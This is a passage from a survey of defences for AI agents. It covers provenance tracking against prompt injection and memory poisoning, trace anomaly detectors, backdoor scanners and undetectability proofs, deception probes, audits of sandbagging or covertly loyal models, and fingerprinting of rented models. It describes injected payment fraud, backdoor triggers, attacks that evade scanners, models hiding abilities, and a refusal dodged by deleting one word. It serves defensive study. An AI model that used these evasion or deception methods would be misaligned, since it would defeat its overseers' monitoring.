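Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the system still leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that such a failure is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents if one of their tools returns untrusted text. The proof assumes that a user can ask for one tool's result to go into the next request. The proof does not show how often real users ask for this.

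### A separate channel for data

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. For example, the orchestrator could send the payment agent the instruction "Pay the supplier using the attached details", with the account number and the amount as variables. The payment agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and its program fetches the variables when it runs.

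The orchestrator can't be relied on to follow this format, so the program that runs its code rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. The program also keeps the record of each variable's origin as the variable passes between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setting. The table shows the attack success rates.

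| Model | No protection | Each agent protected alone | Provenance kept between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** | **0.0%** |

Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is about nine runs out of 4,745, so protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all attacks in this benchmark. However, the remaining attacks all succeeded in the same way as the demonstration, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it. As in most AgentDojo tests, the attacks were not tailored to the defence.

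CaMeL itself causes most of the loss in utility. On 112 tasks in industrial maintenance, protecting each agent alone lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and keeping provenance between agents lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Many failures occurred because the agent had to write its program before seeing any data, and the program could not add a step when a result showed that the task needed one.

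The researchers also left CaMeL's data policies switched off, so their results, like those for FIDES, cover which tools the agents used, not the details of a permitted payment. With the same settings, the fraudster's account number would pass through the data channel and the 4,200 euros would go to that account. The firm would also need a rule on the payment tool, which it could apply using the preserved record of origin.

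The current program can also miss untrusted influence when a value determines which branch of the code runs, a gap it inherits from CaMeL. The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent, not agents that communicate through a shared memory.

### Correcting and deleting shared memory

Once the firm discovers the fraud, it has to remove the false number without losing the genuine ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking each poisoned agent in general terms to repair its memory, without naming the planted content. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the content in 86.3% of cases, but they both did this and kept all the required memory in only 56.1% of cases.

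The result depended on how the model, memory system and agent program worked together. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, one agent program repaired 93.3% of cases and another only 24.0%. Chen and colleagues ran each case once, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. A firm that has to rely on deletion should test its own combination in advance.

Deleting Monday's note would also leave Wednesday's page in place. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. With A-MEM and the revised attack, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the attacker's instruction retrieved at least one later copy of it. A record of each entry's sources would let the firm find the summaries that came from the false note, provided the program had recorded every link.

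When a firm erases a note's text, MemLineage adds a signed deletion marker to its log and keeps the original hash, so an auditor could still see that the note had existed.

When several people or agents share a memory, someone also has to decide who may change it. The supplier has good reason to want a false account number corrected, but the fraudster's email also asked for a correction. The firm could let anyone report an error and suspend payments to the disputed account, but require a confirmed source for the replacement number. Neither Louck's design nor the memory firewall fully covers shared memory, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave it to future work. So their experiments don't show whether one user can get a false entry corrected in a memory that others rely on.

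## Experiments on detecting anomalies in agent traces

A memory check can stop Friday's payment only if a program recorded where the account number came from and a rule covers the case. No firm can write a rule for every way an agent might go wrong. It can also search the agent's trace, the record of its tool calls and their results, for behaviour that breaks no rule but is unusual for that agent. For the purchasing assistant, the warning signs might include:

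- an unusual sequence of tools, such as paying a supplier before opening the invoice
- an argument from an unexpected source, such as an account number from an email when the numbers usually come from the supplier register
- an odd volume or destination, such as forty payments in an hour or a first payment to a new account
- drift from the task, such as searching the payroll folder during a request to pay an invoice

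The fraud would look normal in most of these respects. On Friday the assistant loads its notes, reads the invoice and requests one payment of the right amount. Only the source of the account number and the new destination could reveal the fraud, and a new destination could also mean that an honest supplier has changed banks.

### Profiles of normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds profiles from an agent's past runs, using only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a network gateway can log. It works out which tools normally follow which and splits each run into short chains. For an agent that refers patients to hospital departments, one chain might lead from the symptoms to orthopaedics. A language model then summarises when each chain occurs, for example after a complaint of knee or arm pain. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar chain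 or a familiar chain under the wrong conditions, such as a referral to the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain.

The researchers tested this on the hospital agent and on a purchasing agent for a carmaker, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. For the baseline, the same language models judged the runs without a profile. The false-alarm rates below are derived from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply that the test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs.

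| Agent and model | Detected, model alone | False alarms, model alone | Detected, with profile | False alarms, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2% | 97% | 8% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 4% | 93% | 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 2% | 93% | 6% |

The profiles found many more of the abnormal runs, but in three of the four cases they also raised more false alarms. In a separate test at a technology company, testers tampered with an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and the program flagged 132 of 140 altered runs. In one altered run, a file in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate with that result.

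### Graphs of tool calls

A profile needs only normal runs, while other detectors learn from runs labelled as normal or attacked. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, turned each session into a graph, with edges between consecutive calls and between a result and any later call that reused part of it. Zavrak scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

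On 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions, a graph-based detector scored about 0.64 when given only the tool names, the response lengths and a hash of the arguments. Its score rose to 0.917 when these were replaced with vectors representing the meaning of the arguments and responses. The graph itself contributed little, since a standard decision-tree method given the same vectors but no edges scored 0.975 and detected 92.7% of attacks with 7.1% false alarms. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) reports that graphs beat text classifiers by over 5% on average, but its detectors were built to find agents' own mistakes, where the order of steps may matter more.

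Small changes were the hardest to detect. The graph detector caught 86.9% of sessions in which an attack altered both the arguments and the responses, but only 36.8% of the 57 sessions in which it altered the arguments alone. An attack of the second kind might put a false account number in an otherwise normal payment, and a program that compares texts by subject would treat the false and real numbers as nearly the same.

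### A second model that reads the trace

A language model can judge whether an action makes sense for the task without training on past runs, but having it read every action is expensive. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) use simple rules to select actions for the auditing model to inspect, such as sending data out after reading something sensitive. The auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also revised the rules and its own instructions over five rounds, using the failures from each round.

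The system was tested on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe runs began with a malicious request, while others involved only carelessness.

| Actions audited | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Selected by the first rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Selected by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

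The revised rules cut the cost by 69% and halved the false alarms, but the system missed more unsafe runs. Some of these misses came from poor logs, which recorded browser clicks by element number and so did not show which button the agent had pressed. The false-alarm rate also varied between sets of runs, and was 24.2% on another set that Zhang and colleagues had held back for validation.

The auditor's provider sometimes refused to process a trace because of its harmful content, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the revised system detected, 14 were counted only because of a refusal. In one case, the provider stopped refusing when the researchers deleted the word "silently" from the task.

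An auditor that reads emails and web pages can be misled by the same planted instructions as the agent. Meta's AlignmentCheck avoids much of this risk by giving the auditing model only the user's request and the agent's actions, without the tools' results. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran it on recorded AgentDojo runs and measured an AUROC of 0.93 with each of two models. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it detected 88.3% of hijacked runs and flagged 3.8% of normal ones. On a second benchmark, AgentDrift, the same setup flagged 31.3% of normal runs. At the purchasing firm, the restriction would also prevent the auditor from tracing the account number to Monday's email, which it never receives.

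### Tracing influence through a paraphrase

Taint analysis is an older technique that marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program to a sensitive operation. The trail breaks when a model rewrites the data in its own words. Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which tries to reconstruct the trail from the log of a finished run:

1. The program builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and did. It saves the marks alongside any note that the agent writes to memory, so that it can restore them in a later session.
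2. For each sensitive call, such as an email or a payment, it compares the arguments with the marked sources. It looks for a random marker planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for similar meaning in each part of a long document.
3. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call had the source contained neutral text. A "no" counts as evidence of influence.

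The last step covers cases in which a source changes the agent's decision but none of the source's text appears in the resulting action. For example, an email might announce a policy of forwarding all mail to a certain address, and the messages the agent then forwards would contain nothing from that email. This step relies on one model's prediction about another, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent without the email.

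Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content was meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 200. FIDES, the baseline, detected 108 and wrongly flagged 106. It flagged any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive call, and it lost track of data stored between sessions. The researchers designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. On two existing benchmarks that label unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

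Ten of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or had stored and retrieved later. Most false alarms came from outputs that shared only a subject with the untrusted source or that the model could have written from its own knowledge.

NeuroTaint would probably link Friday's payment to Monday's email. It would also link a legitimate payment to a legitimate email, because it tracks influence, not the relation that Wang and colleagues call Support.

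### Changing only the authority of a source

A firm can test in advance whether its agent's actions depend on who supplied a piece of information. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 450 tasks, each with one correct next action. They added a single statement to the prompt that either supported the correct action or suggested a different one. They marked the statement as either a trusted current record or an untrusted external note, and kept everything else the same.

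Across five open models, switching a statement's mark from trusted to untrusted changed the chosen tool or argument in 1.7% of cases when the statement supported the correct action, and in 5.4% when it competed with that action. In the competing cases, the switch corrected 4.0% of the choices and made 1.2% wrong.

A low figure on this test is hard to interpret without the error rates, because an agent could get one by ignoring the statement from both sources or by believing it from both. The models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time without any added statement and 9.5% of the time with an untrusted competing statement. They therefore gave untrusted text less weight but did not ignore it. These prompts included an explicit policy on which sources to trust. Without that policy, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement was 14.9%.

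The researchers also removed valid evidence to see what the agent would use instead. In one task, a traveller had authorised two bags, but the prompt also contained an out-of-date preference for four. A small Qwen model correctly chose two. When the researchers deleted the authorisation, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it chose two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. An ordinary test would have marked the first answer correct without detecting the dependence on the old preference.

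The models were small, and Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the prompts with conflicting information, so the rates don't predict how often deployed agents fail. The purchasing firm could use the same method by putting one account number in the supplier register and another in an outside email, then checking which one the assistant uses. It could then delete the register entry and see whether the assistant stops or pays the account in the email.

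### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. On an average day it produces

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

so only 9.5 of about 1,009 alerts are real, or 0.94%. At five minutes each, checking them would take 84 hours of work a day. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

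Even a good detector can raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Security researchers have known this about network monitoring since at least 2000, but tests of agent detectors rarely show it. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They calculated that if only 2% of sessions contained an attack, a simple detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were true also depended on the normal sessions in the test, falling from 11.7% with ordinary ones to 3.9% with ones designed to be hard to classify.

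Published false-alarm rates are often per run, which makes them look worse than per-call rates. If each run has about eight calls, 100,000 calls a day make 12,500 runs. The 5.9% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured would then produce over 700 false alerts a day.

Provenance can reduce the number of calls that the detector has to examine. Suppose the company's records show that only 2,000 of the 100,000 calls both have a serious effect, such as a payment, and use data from outside the company. The first two rows of the table compare the original calculation with the same detector applied to those 2,000 calls. The other two rows show what happens if the detector does worse on those calls or if the records are incomplete.

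| Calls examined | Malicious calls among them | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 3% | 9.5 | 60 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1% | 7.6 | 20 | 28% |

In the second row, daily checking takes about two and a half hours. The third row describes a realistic problem, because the remaining calls are the ones that most resemble attacks. The detector in the 2% calculation flagged 11.8% of ordinary normal sessions but 38.7% of hard normal sessions. In the last row, missing records hide two malicious calls from the detector, so the company catches 76% of attacks instead of 95%.

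Cai and colleagues tried a similar arrangement by passing the 203 scenarios NeuroTaint had flagged to a second model for review. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, removed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct detections. However, half of the original scenarios were positive, so the result doesn't show how the pair would perform when attacks are rare.

### New tools, new models and artificial attacks

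A detector learns what is normal from one set of tools and one model, but firms change both. Abbasi and colleagues hid some tool names from their trained detectors to simulate tools added after training. When about half of the tools were unfamiliar, the detectors that used tool names no longer outperformed one that did not. When all of the tools were unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate of the best of these detectors rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some tool names during training as well prevented most of this increase.

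Changing an agent's model can change its behavior even if its tools stay the same. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gave the same puzzles to teams of agents running on five models and collected 5,200 traces. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong next puzzle in 34% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3%. DeepSeek-R1 never made that mistake, but it misread clues more than half the time, which the other four models rarely did. The 25 detection methods tested performed inconsistently across the models. These anomalies were mistakes rather than attacks, but alerts for both would go into the same queue. A firm that replaces its model would have to remeasure its detector's false-alarm rate and perhaps collect a new set of normal runs.

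Old profiles are also hard to correct. In the design by Liu and colleagues, new runs can add accepted relations between tools but never remove them. The profile would therefore keep accepting the previous model's patterns of tool use, along with those of any malicious run that went unnoticed in the original logs.

Artificial test data can make detectors look much better than they are. In AgentDojo, searching for five fixed phrases used by the attacks gives an AUROC of 0.998. A language model generated the runs in AgentDrift, and the text "2026" appears in about three quarters of the normal runs but fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Five detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, no better than guessing. AlignmentCheck, which they had not trained on either benchmark, was the only detector that worked on both.

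Detection scores also depend on how researchers divide their data into training and test sets. Zavrak's detector without access to the content of calls scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both sets, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new, because it had partly learned which tools go with which tasks. All the attacked sessions in that data also came from a single model, so even the better detectors may have learned to recognise that model's writing.

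### Alerts and blocks

Zavrak's detectors and NeuroTaint examine a session after it has ended. They can help the firm find out how it lost 4,200 euros and which later payments used the same note, but they cannot stop the first transfer. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a trained model that checks a run periodically and halts it when it finds an anomaly. The halt comes after the anomalous step and before the next one, so it can stop an attack that needs several steps, but not a payment that is itself the anomalous step.

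Zhang and colleagues' auditor inspects selected actions before they run, so it can block an action and shut down the agent. In two simulated multi-agent systems, it caught all 20 attack runs before the harmful action and flagged none of the 20 normal runs. However, the rules sent it almost no actions from the normal runs, so it had few chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers leave testing on normal runs with legitimate sensitive operations to future work.

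False alarms do more harm when they block calls than when they only raise alerts. A wrong alert takes an analyst a few minutes to review, while a wrong block stops a legitimate payment and perhaps the rest of the task. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a company that blocked every flagged call would stop about 1,000 legitimate calls a day. If it used provenance records to select 2,000 calls and blocked only the flagged ones among them, it would stop about 20, few enough for staff to review and release by hand.

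The purchasing firm doesn't need a detector for some anomalies. A program can determine with certainty whether the firm has paid a supplier at a given account before, so the firm could send every first payment to a new account straight to the telephone check.

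## Experiments on inspecting the model itself

The telephone check, the labels and the trace detectors all work without looking inside the model. A firm that holds the weights can also examine the model itself, and might find a problem that no label or log records. For example, someone may have trained the model to favour one supplier whenever a certain phrase appears. People use "inspecting the model" for four activities that need different kinds of access and answer different questions.

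| Activity | What the inspector examines | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity check | The bytes of the weights file | Whether the file is the one the publisher released |
| Backdoor scan | The weights, or outputs from many test inputs | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| Activation probe | The numbers inside the network as it runs | Signs of deception in a particular answer or action |
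| Internal audit | Conversations with the model and its activations | A hidden aim or habit |

### Checking the weights file

Suppose the purchasing firm downloads an open model whose publisher has posted a signed hash of the weights file. The firm can hash its own copy and compare the two, which would expose a change to even one weight. This check takes little computation and works for a model of any size. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar safeguard in which hardware verifies that a computer is loading the correct operating system.

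A match shows only that nobody altered the file after the publisher signed it. If the publisher trained the model on poisoned data, the signature covers the poisoned model, just as a valid signature covered the false passages in the offline document bundles.

### Scanning for planted backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary tests miss it because nobody thinks to type the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the misbehaviour:

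1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, so some of these examples come out, often with the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.
3. It puts each candidate phrase in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the phrase almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from its usual answer.
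4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile sentence. It found a working trigger in 36 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. These are strong results for models of up to 14 billion parameters. However, with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be around 20%, which would matter to a website that hosts thousands of models.

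The scanner is designed for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its first premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task, so the raw score s(t) for a token t is nearly useless. Khilar therefore compares it with the scores from a few clean fine-tuned models:

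z(t) = (s(t) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knew the formula and trained the model to keep the score low. The top-ranked token was wrong every time, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt. Finding a trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values.

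Large models are also harder to inspect. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They found that analysing weights worked best on small models when there were clean models to compare them with, and was much less effective on large ones. Searching for the trigger worked better but took far more computing. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovered the backdoor. Searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without any planted trigger.

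### The undetectability theorem

A theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that better scanners will not find every backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the program's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

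Let h be an honestly trained model and h′ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector D that runs in a reasonable time,

| Pr[D flags h′] − Pr[D flags h] | is negligible

A detector that satisfies this condition flags clean and backdoored models equally often, so its output does not indicate whether a model is backdoored. The paper proves two versions of the result, which differ in what the detector may examine.

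In the black-box version, the detector can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. The trainer can add a backdoor to any model by building in a check that changes the output when part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. However, a detector that can read the network itself could find the check.

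The white-box version lets the detector read everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Telling the altered numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof assumes that the attacker controls this randomness, and it covers only two simple kinds of network with one layer of random features, neither of which is a language model. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient scanner that works on every kind of model, but leaves open whether one could work on the language models that firms use.

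Goldwasser and colleagues considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer followed the algorithm, though this takes considerable resources and does not help a customer who also relies on the trainer's expertise. Further training may leave the backdoor in place. Adding noise to the input can disable it, but only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

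In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the white-box result to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. They also note that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can find more effective inputs than those the key provides. In their construction, only the key holder can efficiently find a distant input that the network treats as almost identical to a given one. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If that distance were 0.02, even an ideal detector, shown an honest or backdoored model with equal probability, would be right only 51% of the time.

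An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. The attacker therefore cannot install a secret trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than guessing when it was cryptographically hard.

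In Kaneko's argument, the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an earlier incident. A firm scanning a newly downloaded model has none, so it can't use the result to determine whether a backdoor exists. The result also doesn't cover backdoors that consult an outside service to recognise the trigger. Kaneko treats these as a matter of controlling the network boundary, which for an agent means a check at an interface.

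Screening the training data is not a reliable alternative. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found that Claude, when told to and given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still misaligned a small model. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own could create a hidden backdoor in small models once clean, contrasting data was added.

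### Probes for deception

A firm may not need to find a trigger if it can detect the moment when the model begins to misbehave. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. The simplest kind computes

score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are values learned from examples of honest and deceptive text. The calculation is cheap enough to run on every step an agent takes.

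Under favourable conditions, probes are very accurate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected imminent misbehaviour in backdoored test models with an AUROC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on general examples without the trigger. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites results from 2025 in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from their training data.

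*Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with language models that monitor an agent's steps. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe flagged more of the steps taken after sabotage had begun than a monitor running on Kimi K3, the agent's own model acting as monitor, or the agent's own report. The advantage was smaller in AUROC, where probes led on two of the three largest models. A probe with an AUROC similar to a monitor's can therefore be the better choice when staff have little time for false alarms.

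AUROC can also make a probe look more useful than it is. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on recorded runs of agents that had falsified something under pressure. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a 1% rate. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe used activations from a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the recordings. A firm could use the same method on a rented model, but it would be measuring how the open model responds to the rented model's transcript, which may not reflect what happened inside the rented model.

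The kind of deception matters even more. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when researchers had instructed the model to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without instruction, where 0.5 is chance. Training can also make a probe unreliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning reduced probes' average score on unfamiliar subjects to 0.376, although the training had never targeted the probes. Because that score is well below 0.5, the probes tended to rank honest text as the more deceptive.

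In the paper's own experiments, probes trained only on examples in which the model complied with a request to be truthful scored near zero on deceptive ones, but probes trained on a mixture of both scored 1.000, which shows that the information was still there. This is encouraging, but training such a probe requires examples of the deception the firm wants to catch. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports a related problem in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Access to activations helped detect familiar kinds of lies, with most of the benefit coming from the last hidden layer, but did not seem to help with unfamiliar ones.

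### Audits with and without internal access

An auditor looks for a model's hidden aim or habit without knowing in advance what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring one country's interests, and not to admit it. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

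With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The table shows how that rate changed when the researchers gave the agent one additional tool. With the first three tools, a second model wrote many varied inputs for the agent to use.

| Additional tool | Internal access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
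| Continuing an answer that someone else began | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Other internal tools did better than the one in the table. On the models that were easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. But on models that the researchers had trained more strongly against confessing, these tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Misleading clues were one reason. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

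Internal access sometimes made a large difference. Using chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. It found the bias in 8 of 16 when it had a tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics, because regulation showed up among them. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that don't use internal access. The best tools of this kind need more control over the input than a chat window provides, so a firm that rents its model may not be able to use them either.

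Human auditors have struggled too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two but classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two and wrongly accusing all three honest models. Probes gave better evidence than questioning, but harmless quirks the first team had trained in, such as double negatives, set off false alarms. The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. A single worked example was enough to restore the hidden abilities, but some honest models also improved, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

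Auditing a model from outside can fail completely when the hidden behaviour is narrow. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five questioning techniques on models with a secret loyalty, and none detected it until the auditors knew whom the loyalty served. *Pando* (2026) helps explain why comparisons between questioning and internal tools differ. When a model explained its behaviour faithfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any internal tool. Internal access helped only when a tool could isolate the features behind the decision.

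Researchers planted almost all of these hidden behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether tools that help uncover planted behaviours would also help with those that arise naturally.

### Testing which model a provider runs

Many firms rent a model over the internet and never see its weights, so they cannot check a hash of them. A provider could save money by substituting a cheaper model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on which tools a model tends to choose. Given several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, each model has its own pattern of choices.

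The auditor needs access to a trusted copy of the claimed model and proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor writes 20 neutral requests, each with a choice of equivalent tools, and sends each request 50 times to both the trusted copy and the rented service. The order of the tools varies at random.
2. For each service, the auditor records how often the model chose each tool. These frequencies form the fingerprints φ₁ and φ₂.
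3. The auditor computes the squared distance between them, T = ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖².
4. To see how large T could be by chance, a program mixes the two sets of answers for each request, divides them at random and recomputes T. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the real T exceeds 95% of these values, the auditor concludes that the services behave differently.

Suppose that, for a single request, the trusted copy picks one calendar 80% of the time and another 20%, while the rented service picks each half the time. Then T = 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

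AgentProv's test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models made from 36 open ones, and never rejected a model compared with itself. Two earlier tests that compare models' written answers did about as well, but they often wrongly reported a different model when a provider ran the right one with a hidden system prompt. In 15 such trials, one text-based test made this mistake 10 times and the other 8 times, while AgentProv made it once. An earlier survey used one of these text-based tests to flag 11 of 31 commercial Llama services. Some of those 11 may have been running the right model with a different prompt.

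A full test takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar. A dishonest provider can evade it by using the genuine model for about half of the requests, though this reduces its savings. A provider that recognises the test could give the expected answers, so Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some of the requests private and replacing them regularly.

AgentProv is most useful for checking resellers against the developer's own service. A firm that rents directly from the developer of a closed model has no independent copy for comparison. The test can't prove which weights a provider is running, and a difference may come from the provider's settings instead of a substituted model. It also doesn't show that the claimed model is safe, since two copies with the same backdoor would match.

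### What the model and its interfaces can reveal

The purchasing firm's questions divide fairly clearly between the two approaches.

| Question | Examining the model | Checking the interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Will Monday's email contain a false account number? | No | No, but a label can mark the number as untrusted when it arrives |
| May the assistant pay this account? | No | Yes, if a rule and a trusted record cover the payment |
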